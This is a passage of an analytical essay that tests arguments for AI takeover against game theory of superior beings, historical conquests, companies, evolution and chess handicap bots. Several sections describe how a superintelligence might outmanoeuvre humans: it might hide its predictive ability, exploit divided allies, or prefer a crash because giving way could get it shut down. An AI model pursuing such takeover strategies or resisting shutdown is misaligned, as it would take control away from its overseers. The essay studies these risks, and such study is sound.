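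Foreseeing another player's choice sometimes makes no difference. In *Belief in God* (1982), Brams describes a game in which God chooses whether to reveal himself and a person chooses whether to believe in him. God mainly wants the person to believe, and secondarily prefers to stay hidden. The person mainly wants evidence to support whichever view they take, and secondarily prefers to believe. Each player ranks the four possible outcomes from 1 (worst) to 4 (best). God does better by staying hidden whatever the person does, so foreseeing the person's choice gains him nothing. The person can work this out and doesn't believe, which gives God 2 and the person 3. If the person could foresee God's choice, and God knew this, God would reveal himself and the person would believe. God would then get 3 and the person 4, so God would gain more from the person's foresight than from his own.

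### Letting the players move again

Brams's remedy for the paradox is to let play continue after the first outcome. The textbook chapter *Theory of Moves* sets out his rules. Play starts at one of the four outcomes, and either player may switch to their other option. The opponent may then switch too, and they keep taking turns until one of them prefers to stop or play returns to where it began. Only the final outcome counts, and both players choose their moves by reasoning backwards from the end.

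Suppose both drivers have swerved, and the being considers driving straight to get 4. The human would respond by driving straight too. The being would then swerve to escape the crash, and the human would stop there with 4. The being would end up with 2, so it does better to stay put and keep its 3. The same reasoning applies to the human.

In the paradox, the human drives straight and the being swerves, but the being can now switch to driving straight. The human then does better to swerve than to crash, and the being stops there with 4. By opening straight, the human has earned 2 instead of the 3 that swerving would have earned. If the being opens by driving straight, the human again does at least as well by swerving first and switching later. Both players therefore have reason to begin by swerving, whatever they expect from each other, and both get 3. The being's foresight no longer hurts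 it, because the human can't gain by driving straight and relying on the being to predict it.

This remedy works only if the players can pass through the crash unharmed. The textbook assumes that players neither gain nor lose anything from outcomes they pass through, which may be roughly true of a diplomatic standoff but not of a car crash or a nuclear war.

The remedy also makes stamina important. Once both drivers are heading for a crash, each would rather the other gave way, and the one who can hold out longer does better. In *Moving power*, Brams (1993) studies the ability to keep moving when the other player must eventually stop. He thinks Egypt had this kind of power in its conflict with Israel. Israel prevailed in all five wars they fought between 1948 and 1973, but it could not stabilise the situation afterwards, and the conflict went on until the 1979 peace treaty.

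One of the meanings Brams gives to omnipotence is moving power, the ability to outlast an opponent, and he finds that it can override the harm done by omniscience. A being with moving power doesn't have to settle for 2, because it can drive straight and wait for the human to give way. Another meaning is staying power, the ability to delay one's first choice until the opponent has chosen, with further moves to follow. This is close to foresight, since the player who waits knows what the other has done. In 57 of the 78 games it makes no difference who has staying power, but in 20 of the other 21 it helps the player who has it. So knowing the other side's choice is rarely a handicap for a player who can still act afterwards.

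Brams finds that none of the three powers (moving power, staying power and the power to make threats) helps the superior being in 31 of the 57 games in which the players disagree about which outcome is best. He calls its powerlessness in such games "more the rule than the exception". However, each player in these games has only two options, so they leave out the advantage of thinking of a third, which might be the main reason a much more intelligent opponent would be dangerous.

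### Objections to putting God in a game

Jordan (2023) argues in *Game theory and omniscience* that the paradox has no resolution in normal games, where each player chooses only once. This seems right. Brams's extra moves replace the original game with a different one, and if the crash is final, the all-knowing player still gets 2. Which of these games people and a powerful machine would be playing depends on what they were fighting over and whether either could recover from a clash.

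Jordan adds that another divine property, perfect benevolence, might also be a liability in normal games, since you can safely drive straight at someone who would never let you get hurt. But he thinks omniscience is sometimes an asset, because it protects a player from what he calls the paradox of altruism, in which people who are each trying to do the best for the other leave everyone worse off. In O. Henry's story "The Gift of the Magi", a wife sells her hair to buy a chain for her husband's watch, while he sells the watch to buy combs for her hair. If either had known what the other was doing, they could have avoided this.

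A more general objection is that God cannot be a player in such games. Open's *Playing with God*, a magazine review of *Divine Games*, points out that game theory usually assumes common knowledge, meaning that the players know each other's options and preferences, know that the other knows them, and so on without end. The review argues that this assumption fails when one player knows things the other never could. But the paradox needs much less than common knowledge, because the human only has to know that the being foresees their choice and would rather swerve than crash.

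Knowing even that much about the being's preferences may be difficult, and Brams's results depend on the preferences he assigns. In *Belief in God* he accepts that if God preferred to reveal himself to believers, both players could get their best outcome. In another of Brams's games, God decides whether to test someone, and Brams applies it both to Abraham's sacrifice of Isaac and to temptation. Vierling-Claassen (2008), reviewing *Superior Beings*, thinks these are very different tests that may need separate treatment, with preferences that vary from one religion to another.

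The magazine review also notes that Brams limits the being's omniscience and omnipotence. An unlimited God playing Chicken could lift the other car off the road or make the crash harmless, so the game is a poor model of the God of theism. It may be a better model of a machine that predicts people very well but still needs things they could destroy. Brams doesn't claim to have discovered how a superior being would behave. In the second edition of *Superior Beings* (Brams, 2007), he describes his game theory as nonstandard and says emphatically that the book is not a scientific work.

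### What people would need in order to exploit a predictor

A player can exploit an opponent that predicts well, even if the opponent isn't omniscient. The forum post *Agent-Simulates-Predictor Variant of the Prisoner's Dilemma* quotes a game from a 2015 paper by Soares and Fallenstein. A human and a program each write down a whole number from 0 to 10. If the numbers add up to 10 or less, each player gets the number of dollars they wrote; otherwise, both get nothing. The program can simulate the human completely. The human knows that the program is a very good predictor and writes 9. The program predicts this and writes 1, because any higher number would earn it nothing.

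People could do the same to a superintelligence only if their commitment were real. If they were going to back down at the last moment, a good predictor would foresee it and keep going. One commenter on the post observes that a rock resting on the accelerator can beat any intelligent opponent at Chicken. Another replies that the rock has the advantage because it has nothing to lose, not because it is stupid. People do have something to lose, and they change their minds. A government that threatened to destroy its own data centres unless a machine gave way would have to be willing to do it, and so would whoever was in office when the time came.

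People would also have to know that the machine could predict them, and the machine would have a reason to hide that ability. How accurate its predictions need to be depends on the stakes. In a smaller version of the number game, a bold demand pays $2 if the program foresees it and gives way, and nothing otherwise, while a modest demand pays a certain $1. A player who wants the most money on average should make the bold demand if the program is right more than half the time.

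If a crash is much worse than swerving, we need far more confidence to drive straight. Suppose that making the machine swerve is worth 1 to us, swerving ourselves is worth 0, and crashing is worth −1,000. We should then drive straight only if we are more than 99.9% sure that the machine will foresee it and give way. The table doesn't show this because it only ranks the outcomes, and the ranks would be the same if a crash were only slightly worse than swerving.

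The trick also requires that the machine would rather give way than crash. If we swap its two lowest-ranked outcomes, so that it would rather crash than swerve alone, driving straight becomes its best choice whatever we do. We then do best to swerve, even though it still foresees our move. A machine might have such preferences if it had copies of itself elsewhere, or if it expected its makers to shut it down for giving way. Many conflicts would also not resemble Chicken. For example, if a machine could disable our defences before we noticed, we could not threaten it with a crash.

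### A predictor that does not give way

The paradox assumes that a being which foresees that we will drive straight will make its best reply. Some decision theorists think this is a mistake, because more knowledge should never leave a rational agent worse off when it can always do what it would have done without the knowledge. The being could adopt a policy of driving straight at anybody who is counting on it to swerve. If we knew about the policy, we would swerve, and the being would get 4 without crashing. A commenter on the number game similarly suggests that the program would do better if it modified itself to write 9 every time.

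Never giving way would be a bad policy against a rock, which keeps going whatever the being does. A better policy may be to give way to rocks but not to people who act like rocks to gain an advantage. A good predictor could tell the two apart by working out what each would do against an opponent known never to give way. The human in the number game would back down, since the bold demand makes sense only against a program that gives way.

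People might respond by making themselves as unresponsive as rocks, for example by building weapons that fire automatically. But a predictor could also refuse to give way to rocks made for this purpose, and then both sides might crash. It isn't obvious who gets to commit first when each side is reasoning about the other's reasoning. Being the better predictor doesn't settle this, because a side that can't follow the argument may go ahead anyway.

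Foresight, commitment and freedom of action are separate sources of power, and a machine could have a great deal of one without much of the others. The program that writes 1 predicts perfectly but gets the smaller share. A driver will swerve to avoid a rock, even though the rock predicts nothing. A being that can lift the other car off the road needs neither foresight nor commitment. This weakens any version of premise 2 on which superior knowledge alone is enough for control despite our opposition. The reassurance is limited, though, because a superintelligence would probably also be good at finding ways to commit itself and at avoiding games it expected to lose.

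## Comparisons with animals, conquerors, companies and evolution

Arguments about gods and perfect predictors can only show what would follow if such beings existed. People who worry about AI therefore also appeal to real cases in which one side had far more power than another. They mention humans and other animals, small armies that conquered large empires, companies and states that can do what no individual can, and natural selection, which produced every living thing without thought. These cases support premises 1 and 2 only if a superintelligence would have whatever gave the stronger side its power.

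### Humans and other animals

Bostrom observes that the fate of gorillas now depends more on us than on them. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, uses "gorilla problem" to mean the question of whether people could stay in charge of machines more intelligent than themselves. Our brains are nearly three times as large as a gorilla's, and the comparison suggests that a machine with a similar lead over us could decide our future with little effort.

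However, the gap in intelligence is a poor guide to how the weaker side will fare. Beetles are much less intelligent than gorillas, but gorillas are endangered, while farmers have fought the Colorado potato beetle since the nineteenth century without getting rid of it. Gorillas are few, breed slowly and live in forests that people want to log, mine or farm. Grace (2022) makes a similar point in *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case*, noting that elephants are cleverer than gnats but don't rule them. Humans are numerous, as beetles are, but we are more like gorillas in our size, slow breeding and need for land.

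Grace also doubts that individual intelligence explains human dominance. She compares Alice, a genius in the Stone Age, with Bob, an average American today. Alice might struggle all day to get a pot of water, while Bob can order drinks from across the oceans. Bob's power comes from what other people discovered and built, and from the banks and messaging systems that let strangers work together. She thinks that without these, human-level intelligence gets you "a piece of rope after millions of lifetimes".

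The anthropologist Joseph Henrich defends this view in his book *The Secret of Our Success*. His examples include European explorers who starved in places where the local hunter-gatherers lived well. Grace calls the book the canonical reference but says she hasn't read it.

The timing supports the cultural view. People 50,000 years ago had brains much like ours, so better brains can't explain why our power over other species has grown so much since then. But chimpanzees also live in groups and learn from one another, and they have had as long as we have to build up a culture. Something about human minds lets us copy and improve on each other's discoveries well enough for them to accumulate. So individual cognition may explain why we have this kind of culture, and culture may explain most of what we have done since. The danger from a machine depends heavily on which kind of advantage it has.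 One that differed from us as Alice differs from an average hunter-gatherer might achieve little by itself, but one with some new ability as important as cumulative culture could gain as much power over us as we have over chimpanzees.

Vinding (2018), in *Why Altruists Should Perhaps Not Prioritize Artificial Intelligence*, complains that people use "intelligence" both for cognitive ability and for the ability to achieve goals in general. If we all woke up tomorrow with an IQ of 200, our cars would go no faster and our power stations would produce no more energy. We might improve them more quickly, but he says most of our machines already run at 15 to 40% of the maximum efficiency that physics allows. Efficiency in that range can double only once or twice before reaching the limit.

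This is a good objection to the idea that thinking alone makes everything possible, but a weaker one to premise 2, because a limit on engines applies to us as well as to the machine. A machine trying to defeat us wouldn't need better power stations than ours if it could gain control of the ones we have. Vinding also finds it hard to imagine a machine gaining that control, because so many people have to cooperate to keep the infrastructure running.

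### A machine that inherits our culture

If culture made us powerful, a machine might acquire that culture too. A machine that has read the internet starts with much of what humanity took thousands of years to learn. Grace points out that some knowledge isn't written down. People pick up customs by living among others, and a factory owner benefits from the builders' work without having to understand it. Still, her best guess is that AI systems would be better than us at absorbing information and at coordinating. If so, the cultural explanation of human success gives us little reason to worry less about AI.

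It does change the kind of power we should expect. Bob can use modern technology because he has a job, a bank account and legal rights, which people might not give to a machine. If its owners sell its work and keep the money, it may do brilliant research for years without becoming more powerful itself.

The cultural view also makes it less likely that one slightly superhuman machine could outdo everybody. Grace's example is the Manhattan Project, which took about a hundred thousand people several years, even with John von Neumann, one of the cleverest people who ever lived, working on it. In her view, anyone who expects a machine a little smarter than a person to make better weapons than that by itself is wrong by a factor of about a hundred thousand. She allows an exception for tasks that depend on the best individual. If several mathematicians can solve problems of difficulty 9 but nobody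 can solve a 10, society as a whole can't solve a 10 either, so the first machine that can is ahead of all of society at that task.

This is much less reassuring if the system can be copied. With enough computers, a developer who can run one program as good as an excellent physicist can run 100,000 of them, and they could pass on what they learn much faster than people can. But most of the Manhattan Project's workers built and operated plants, and copies of a program would still need some way to act on the physical world. The copies may also share the same blind spots, whereas a human culture improves partly because different people try different things.

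Grace also cites evidence from ordinary life that intelligence doesn't give a large advantage. By her rough figures, people with an IQ of 130 earn only about $6,000 to $18,500 a year more than average, and Mensa, the society for people with high IQs, isn't a major force in the world. That is unsurprising, since its members mostly have the same tools, laws and lifespans as everybody else. These facts suggest that a small lead in intelligence gives little advantage among people who can all buy the same technology, but they are weaker evidence about a lead as large as the one assumed in premise 1.

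### Small armies and large empires

The Spanish and Portuguese conquests of the sixteenth century seem to show that a small lead is sometimes enough to win. *Cortés, Pizarro, and Afonso as Precedents for Takeover* (Kokotajlo, 2020) describes three commanders who each defeated far larger opponents within a few years. The table lists their advantages separately.

| | Own soldiers | Weapons | Disease | Local allies |
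|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cortés, Mexico, 1519–21 | About 500, later 1,000 | Steel, guns and horses, all new to the Aztecs | Smallpox from 1520 | 80,000–200,000 by the end |
| Pizarro, Peru, from 1532 | 168 | The same, new to the Incas | Epidemic before he arrived | Some Inca generals, during a civil war |
| Afonso, Indian Ocean, 1506–13 | Usually about 1,000 | Somewhat better ships, armour and cannon | Not a factor | Yes, in many places |

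Kokotajlo thinks technology only partly explains the conquests. If Cortés had trained 500 local warriors to use his equipment and gone home, they would probably not have conquered Mexico. He guesses the other factor was the invaders' skill at strategy and diplomacy, which they had acquired through practice. The Spanish had already conquered the Canary Islands, Pizarro could learn from Cortés, and the Portuguese had been seizing ports around Africa for a century. He concludes that an AI might take over without miraculous inventions if it were about as cunning relative to its opponents as these men were.

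ICT, a Native American news outlet, reports that the historian Matthew Restall considers it a myth that the Spanish simply outwitted the Aztecs. The Aztecs were experienced diplomats themselves, and Restall attributes their defeat to disease, political rivalries and Spanish steel. In *Seven Myths of the Spanish Conquest* (2003), he also rejects the story that they submitted because they thought the Spanish were divine, and Kokotajlo agrees.

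Smallpox came to Mexico with a second Spanish expedition in the spring of 1520. McCaa (1994) uses Spanish and Aztec records to trace its spread in *Spanish and Nahuatl Views on Smallpox and Demographic Catastrophe*. It reached the Aztec capital, Tenochtitlan, in September or October, after the inhabitants had driven Cortés out. Cuitlahuac, the ruler who had expelled him, died of it after reigning for only eighty days. So many other chiefs died that some towns asked Cortés to choose their successors. A new ruler normally established his authority by raiding subject towns, but Cuitlahuac's young successor had no time to do so, and Cortés won the towns over one at a time.

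Historians disagree about how many people this first epidemic killed. Francis Brooks called it a mild attack like those in Europe. McCaa rejects this and prefers a death rate well above European levels but below the 50% reported in an old chronicle. Even if half the people of Tenochtitlan had died, the remaining 100,000 or so would have outnumbered the Spaniards by a hundred to one. So disease alone can't explain the Spanish victory, particularly as it also killed Cortés's allies.

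Cortés's local allies explain more of his victory. His final army had 1,000 Spaniards and at least 80,000 local warriors, so it was at most about 1.2% Spanish. Dyck (2024) reviews eight recent books on the conquests in *Exorcising the Ghosts of Prescott from Conquest Historiography* and thinks it misleading to ask how so few people defeated such large empires. The Tlaxcalans and others joined the Spaniards to further their own aims. In one of the books, Stefan Rinke treats the fall of Tenochtitlan as the climax of a larger war among the region's peoples. Restall now regrets even the phrase "native allies", because local leaders often started the alliances themselves.

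Dyck's review also describes failures that make the successes look less inevitable. Pedro de Alvarado, who had served under Cortés, led an expedition in 1534 to seize the northern part of the Inca empire. Many of its members died in the snow of the Andes, and a rival Spaniard got there before him. A German banking family governed Venezuela for less than thirty years. Kokotajlo argues that he didn't cherry-pick, since the two biggest empires in the Americas both fell. But two empires are a small sample, and the second conqueror learned from the first.

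Afonso de Albuquerque's campaign is the best evidence for Kokotajlo's view, because disease didn't help him and his opponents often had more cannon. But he aimed to hold ports, which is much easier than ruling an empire. He also had plenty of help. Scammell (1980), in *Indigenous Assistance in the Establishment of Portuguese Power in Asia*, notes that Albuquerque's recruits at Goa ranged from mercenaries to dancing girls and included war elephants. Scammell attributes European success largely to local divisions and local aid. Sharman (2018), in *Myths of military revolution*, adds that before the Industrial Revolution, Europeans succeeded abroad mainly by finding local support and deferring to powerful states.

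Subrahmanyam and Parker (2008), in *Arms and the Asian*, give more weight to weapons. A slight military edge was decisive in the Americas, where people had no experience of guns or steel, but not in Asia, where people had both. Pizarro brought down the Incas with 168 men and 67 horses, a force that could not have destroyed the Mughal Empire. Guns also lost their novelty quickly. When Babur, who later founded the Mughal Empire, attacked Bajaur in 1519, the defenders had never seen matchlock guns and made obscene gestures at the noise. By the end of the day, his men had shot eight or ten of them, and nobody dared to look over the wall. Babur used guns again when he conquered Delhi in 1526, and within about ten years the armies of northern India commonly had them.

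A superintelligence might well have better weapons and better plans. It would have no practice at taking over the world, although Kokotajlo suggests that intelligence might make up for this. It would be immune to human diseases. Whether it found allies would depend on us, but many people would probably hope to use it against their rivals. Kokotajlo so imagines a war between people with AI advisers and people without them, after which the advisers turn out to be in charge. This is more plausible than a war of humans against robots, and the Spaniards similarly went on to betray the peoples who had fought beside them.

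But the conquerors never faced a large society that was united against them, so their success doesn't show that a small force can control one. Premise 2 refers to "our opposition", as if humanity would act as a single player, but the conquests suggest that the premise is easier to satisfy when humanity is divided.

### Companies and states

Existing companies provide a test of the argument. A large company can design aircraft or run a global payments system, which no individual could do. Grace takes the standard case for AI risk and replaces "AI system" with "corporation". On this version of the argument, companies pursue goals because doing so is profitable. Nobody knows how to give them exactly the goals that humanity would choose, and a company that cared only about revenue might do well for a while but cause great harm later. Companies are also more capable than any individual, so we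 should expect them to gather power until they control the future. Most people don't believe that conclusion, so either the argument is wrong or it leaves out a relevant difference between companies and machines.

The most natural reply is that companies consist of people, and an employee who learns that the firm plans something monstrous can refuse, resign or call a journalist. Grace anticipates this reply, and also the replies that companies aren't intelligent enough or don't act consistently enough. She answers that the original argument should then mention these differences, because its conclusion would depend on them. She is right, and the argument needs the extra premise that the machine will lack the restraints that keep companies tolerable.

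A company's size is one of those restraints. A firm with 100,000 employees contains almost five billion pairs of people who might need to understand each other, and managers spend much of their time dealing with the consequences. Departments compete for money, and staff look after their own careers. Copies of one machine might coordinate much better, but this isn't guaranteed, because even identical copies would have different goals if each aimed to preserve itself. Under Genewein and colleagues' strict definition, a superintelligence would still do the work better than the best companies, despite any coordination problems.

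Dependence on people is probably a stronger restraint. A company needs workers, customers and suppliers, so it would not benefit from a world without people. An AI system would also depend on people at first, to make its chips and run its power stations, but it would need them less as machines took over these jobs. In a partly similar case, political scientists have argued that governments funded by oil revenue answer less to their citizens than governments funded by taxes, although they disagree about how strong the effect is.

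States can also fine companies or break them up. When states were weak or far away, some companies behaved more like conquerors. The English East India Company came to rule much of India with an army made up mostly of Indian soldiers. After many of those soldiers rebelled in 1857, the British state took over the company's territory. So a company's good behaviour is partly evidence that the institutions around it are strong.

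Being made up of people is not always enough to restrain an institution. In the twentieth century, some states killed millions of their own subjects, and enough officials went along with it. But these states still needed most of their people alive to grow food, work in factories and serve in the army. A machine that no longer needed anybody would not have that restraint, and it would have no conscience to restrain it either unless its makers had managed to give it something like one.

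The comparison also depends on whom the machine would be competing with. Grace points out that "human level" rises as people get better tools. An AI agent that makes pictures would be far faster than an artist of 2015, but perhaps hardly faster than an artist with the software of late 2022. If companies and governments have AI tools almost as good as a hostile machine, its advantage over them may be small. Even then, she sees some advantages for the machine. People may have no equivalent tool, the machine can take account of its final goal in every part of its work, and it doesn't lose time passing results between a person and a tool. That delay might matter a great deal in a cyberattack that is over in minutes, though it matters little in a research project that lasts for years.

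### Natural selection

Natural selection has had larger effects than any company, and it is an optimiser without being an agent. Organisms vary, some leave more offspring than others, and the offspring inherit some of the traits responsible. *An Alien God* (2007), an essay by Yudkowsky, begins with the results, such as a rabbit's legs for running and a fox's jaws for tearing. Before Darwin, it was reasonable to infer a designer from them, as William Paley inferred a watchmaker from a watch.

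If evolution were a designer, it would be a strange one. The same process equips foxes to catch rabbits and rabbits to escape from foxes. It also produced a human retina with the nerve fibres in front of the cells that detect light, which leaves us with a blind spot. *Evolution as alien god*, a short summary of the idea, recommends asking what kind of god evolution would be, because people who know it has no mind still picture a spirit that works for the good of the species.

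A simple example shows how a blind process can achieve so much. Suppose a device has 20 switches and works best when all of them are in the right position. There are 1,048,576 ways to set them, so finding the best one is worth 20 bits of optimisation power. Resetting every switch at random until they are all right takes about a million attempts on average. If each correct switch makes the device work a little better, a procedure that flips one random switch at a time and keeps only the improvements takes about 59 flips on average, starting with half the switches right. An engineer who understands the wiring can set them all correctly without any trials. All three methods end with the same 20 bits, so the score doesn't show how long the search took or whether it involved any understanding.

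Natural selection resembles the procedure that keeps improvements. It does well when small changes help immediately, and badly when things have to get worse before they can get better. People can pull down a house to build a better one, but natural selection can't turn an animal's retinas round if the intermediate stages would leave a few thousand generations blind.

Evolution is also slow. By the usual approximations in population genetics, a new mutation that gives its carriers an advantage of *s* has a chance of about 2*s* of spreading to the whole population, and takes about (2/*s*) × ln *N* generations to do so in a population of *N*. If the advantage is 3% and the population is 100,000, the mutation has a 6% chance of spreading and is otherwise lost by chance, even though it is useful. When it does spread, it takes about 770 generations, which for humans is roughly 20,000 years. A person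 with a useful idea can tell everyone about it in a day, and a developer can install an improvement on every copy of a program at once.

The difference arises because selection can't test a change before it happens. Yudkowsky (2007), in *Thou Art Godshatter*, describes it as a process that "sort-of reasons consequentially", but only through what happens to organisms. A planner can imagine a thousand designs and build one, but its predictions may be wrong, which is an error selection can't make because it has no beliefs. A superintelligence would still have to check some of its plans by experiment and wait for the results.

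Planning doesn't always succeed against evolution, either. People eradicated smallpox, which had killed enormous numbers of them, through a deliberate campaign that ended in 1980. They have done less well against the potato beetle, which keeps evolving resistance and has done so to dozens of insecticides. This happens without any planning by the beetle, because each spraying kills the susceptible insects and the survivors produce the next generation. So even a much more intelligent opponent can struggle against a process with enough variation, short generations and many trials.

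*Evolution is dumb and slow, right*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, grants that evolution took about four billion years to produce us, but argues that people who dismiss it as a poor algorithm overlook that it is a physical process, not just something that happens inside a computer. This seems relevant to AI because if systems copy themselves with variations, the ones that spread best will become common whether or not anybody wanted them to. *The Selfish Machine*, a philosophy paper, suggests that we expect alien minds to be domineering because they would probably be products of natural selection, which is ruthlessly competitive. Developers, like dog breeders, have more control over what they keep than nature does. The expectation fits AI better if competition, rather than a developer's choice, decides which systems survive.

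Natural selection changed the world without consciousness or human-like desires, so it is a good reply to anyone who says that a machine would need them to do the same. It is much less useful as a model of a superintelligence in a conflict, because it doesn't anticipate what its opponents will do or pursue a single plan against them. Natural selection also bears on premise 3. It favoured traits that spread genes, but the people it produced use contraception and eat more sweets than is good for them. Yudkowsky uses such examples to show that a process can powerfully shape minds without making them pursue what it selected for. Training may do the same, although developers can look at the results and try again.

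### Why the cases do not give the size of the gap

In all four cases, the stronger side drew on resources that had built up over time or that many others supplied. Humans had culture, Cortés had a huge army of Tlaxcalans and other enemies of the Aztecs, companies have staff and capital, and natural selection worked on whole populations over billions of years. Individual brilliance mattered less than the comparisons usually suggest. It also mattered whether the weaker side could copy the advantage in time. Gorillas can't learn to farm and the Aztecs had only two years, but the armies of northern India had guns within a decade of Babur's victory.

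This suggests what to look for in AI, but not how much of it there will be. Grace thinks the outcome depends partly on the total amount of thinking that machines do towards their own ends. If together they amounted to slightly more than one von Neumann, they probably couldn't take over the world, but if they amounted to a million modern civilisations, they probably could. Both would exceed us in some sense, and an analogy with gorillas fits both equally well. Brain size, numbers of soldiers, company revenue and generations of beetles also have no common unit, so nobody can average the cases to get an estimate.

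The cases also don't separate intelligence from the other advantages that came with it. Grace distinguishes two claims that the usual argument treats as one. The first is that whoever has more control now will tend to gain even more later. The second is that whoever is more intelligent will gain control even from a party that starts with more of every other advantage. Human dominance today is mostly evidence for the first claim, since humans already have the guns, the land and the numbers. A new machine would begin with few resources of its own, so premise 2 needs the second claim. To test that claim, we would have to vary intelligence and resources independently, which we can't do with historical cases such as the siege of Tenochtitlan.

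## Skill against material in chess and Go

Handicap games can test skill against material in a way that history can't, because players can change the material on each side while their skill stays the same. In chess, the stronger player can give odds by starting without a piece, such as a knight or the queen. In Go, the weaker player can place several stones on the board before the stronger one moves. The handicap at which both sides score equally shows how much material makes up for the gap in skill.

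### Elo ratings and an amateur's experiment

Chess players measure strength with Elo ratings, which predict how any two players will score against each other. For a player rated *d* points below the opponent,

expected score = 1 / (1 + 10^(d/400))

where a win counts as 1 and a draw as one half. Two equal players each expect 0.5. A player who is 200 points weaker expects about 0.24, and one who is 400 points weaker expects 1/11, or about 0.09.

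The blogger titotal, in *When do "brains beat brawn" in Chess?*, applied this formula to a match against Stockfish 14, one of the strongest chess programs. titotal estimates Stockfish's rating at 3549 and their own FIDE (international chess federation) rating at about 1100. The gap is 2,449 points, and 10^(2449/400) is about 1.33 million, so titotal should expect to score about one point in 1.3 million games. This is an extrapolation, because the formula is crude for very large gaps. titotal thinks the real chance is even lower, about the same as the chance of stumbling on a bug in the program.

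titotal then removed some of Stockfish's pieces. With queen odds, titotal lost only one game in ten. When Stockfish started without its two bishops, each side won two games. With rook odds, titotal lost about 20 games before getting a draw and needed about 30 more to get a win, a success rate of roughly 2%. With knight odds, titotal lost every time.

By the usual values, a pawn is worth 1 point, a knight or bishop 3, a rook 5 and a queen 9, so a full army has 39 points, not counting the king. Without its queen, Stockfish has 30 points, so the amateur has 30% more material. If the two sides then trade all their bishops and knights, the amateur has 27 points to Stockfish's 18, which is 50% more. Trading also removes the pieces that Stockfish needs to set traps. So the side with more material should trade whenever it can, although an even trade doesn't change the difference in points.

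Two bishops helped much more than a rook, although their nominal value is only one point higher. titotal's explanation is that a rook starts shut in a corner and is most useful late in the game. Until then, the amateur is in effect playing Stockfish with equal forces, and by the time the extra rook can join in, Stockfish has usually won back most of the material.

The value of extra material also depends on the skill of the player who has it. titotal quotes the chess grandmaster Larry Kaufman, who thinks an extra knight is worth about 1,000 rating points to an international master (one title below grandmaster), about 600 to a player rated 1800, and perhaps 50 to an average eight-year-old. Young children give pieces away so often that they may not keep an extra one for long. This is why titotal's father, who was far weaker than Stockfish, could give his child a queen and still win many of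 their games.

titotal's target was an argument by Robert Miles, who makes videos about AI safety. Miles compares a war against a superintelligence to a game between an amateur and a grandmaster, and says that we don't need to work out the details to know who will win. titotal replies that an amateur can beat even Stockfish with an extra queen, so there must be some imbalance of resources that intelligence can't overcome. If people discovered a hostile AI early, they might have such an advantage, since they would have the world's armies while it still depended on them for electricity and computers. titotal admits that the experiment says very little about how large the real-world equivalent of a queen would have to be.

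### Engines that expect mistakes

The experiment measured how well Stockfish plays without a queen, and a program can play much better than that. Stockfish chooses its moves assuming the opponent will find the best replies. This works well from an equal position, but in a lost position it makes Stockfish give up its best chances.

Suppose, as an invented example, that an engine is a queen down and has two possible moves. A quiet move delays defeat, and a human will still win 95% of the time. The other move sets a trap. The right reply wins quickly for the human, but 30% of humans will miss it and lose. An engine that is designed for perfect opponents will choose the quiet move, because both moves lose against perfect play and the quiet one takes longer. An engine that accounts for human mistakes will set the trap and win 30% of the time instead of 5%.

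Developers of Leela Chess Zero, an open-source program that learned chess by playing against itself, have built a family of bots on this principle, and anyone can play them on Lichess. LeelaQueenOdds starts without its queen, and LeelaPieceOdds offers many combinations of missing pieces. Kaufman describes in *One million games by LeelaOddsBots* how volunteers trained the bots' networks. They generated between 100,000 and 500,000 games in which a strong network always played the side with missing pieces against a network that imitated human players. A network trained on these games learned expert play for the side with missing pieces and human play, including typical mistakes, for the other.

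Training on handicap positions also helped by getting the networks used to strange positions. According to Leela Chess Zero's *The Leela Piece Odds Challenge* (2024), the ordinary networks played especially badly without their bishops and seemed to play as if the missing pieces were still there. It's therefore hard to tell how much of the improvement came from expecting mistakes.

An experiment in *Search-contempt* (Joshi, 2025) isolates the second effect better. Before each move, Leela examines thousands of possible continuations, concentrating increasingly on the moves that look best for each side. A short search therefore includes many plausible mistakes by the opponent, but a long one drops them. Joshi's method fixes each opponent reply's share of the search early on. If a tempting but bad reply has a 30% share at that point, it keeps roughly that share even after further search shows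 why it is bad. The engine keeps improving its own moves as usual.

Joshi tested both methods at queen odds against a fixed opponent.

| Positions examined per move | Ordinary search | Opponent's replies frozen |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 23% | 37% |
| 800 | 35% | 58% |
| 20,000 | 25% | 82% |

With ordinary search, the engine won less often when it thought for longer. Kaufman (2025) had noticed the same thing while running the bots on his home computers, and explains in *GM Joel Benjamin vs Leela Knight Odds Classical match* that "searching deeper just convinces the engine that everything is hopeless", so it picks whichever move would hold out longest against a program like Stockfish. Freezing the replies solved the problem and added about 150 rating points against people online.

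This matters for premise 2 because the 20,000-position engine searches as much of the game in the middle column as in the right-hand one. It is better at beating its opponent because it predicts the opponent's moves more accurately. The bots still use only a general model of how people play, and *Some data from LeelaPieceOdds* (Gillen, 2025) suggests that a bot could do better by studying a particular player's past games.

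A good model of human error is only part of the explanation. In a discussion of one of the matches, *Hikaru completes trilogy with Leela* (2025), Kaufman says that the side with less material should avoid even trades against any opponent, because being behind by 9 to 8 is better than being behind by 5 to 4. In his tests, the bots also did much better than ordinary engines when giving odds to programs that imitate people, and he expects their advantage to be smaller against traditional engines.

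LeelaQueenOdds improved quickly. In early 2024, Leela Chess Zero's *Update on playing with piece odds against Lc0 on Lichess* estimated the bot's Lichess rating in games of moderate length at about 1800. By December, the project put it between 2000 and 2700, depending on how much time people had. titotal's Lichess rating for such games was 1600, so even if the bot was rated 2000, the formula predicts that titotal would score 9% against it, compared with about 90% against Stockfish with the same handicap. titotal had measured how much an extra queen is worth against Stockfish, and it was worth far less against a program with a different aim.

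titotal's broader point survives, because some handicaps are too large for the new bots as well. One commenter on Gillen's post had played about 15 ordinary games of chess in a lifetime. Against LeelaPieceOdds without its bishops and knights, this person won at the ninth attempt, mostly by avoiding mistakes and trading pieces.

### What the Lichess games show

Gillen downloaded the results of LeelaPieceOdds's games and sorted them by handicap, the human's rating and time limit. The 14 handicaps ranged from missing two knights to missing the queen and both rooks. Most of the usable data came from blitz games, usually about five minutes for each player, and rapid games, usually about fifteen. The bot always moves quickly, so a longer time limit helps only the human. Gillen found that the bot overcame its disadvantage more often than not, and compares playing it to playing while tired, because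 the human keeps blundering.

Gillen thinks these data make the bot look too strong. People who start winning consistently tend to stop or switch to a smaller handicap, while people who keep losing find it interesting and keep playing. Many also copy the bot's fast pace and play worse than they would against a person. A commenter adds that people may resign early because the games don't affect their ratings and the bot always accepts a rematch. Some of the groups are small, and one person who played over a thousand games caused a spike in the results for players rated 1400 to 1499. When a reader asked for a single rating for the bot at each handicap, Gillen fitted a curve to the results and guessed that the resulting ratings were a couple of hundred points too high.

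These biases are smaller in arranged matches, where the players agree on the number of games in advance or play for money. They are also smaller for experts who have played a particular bot many times.

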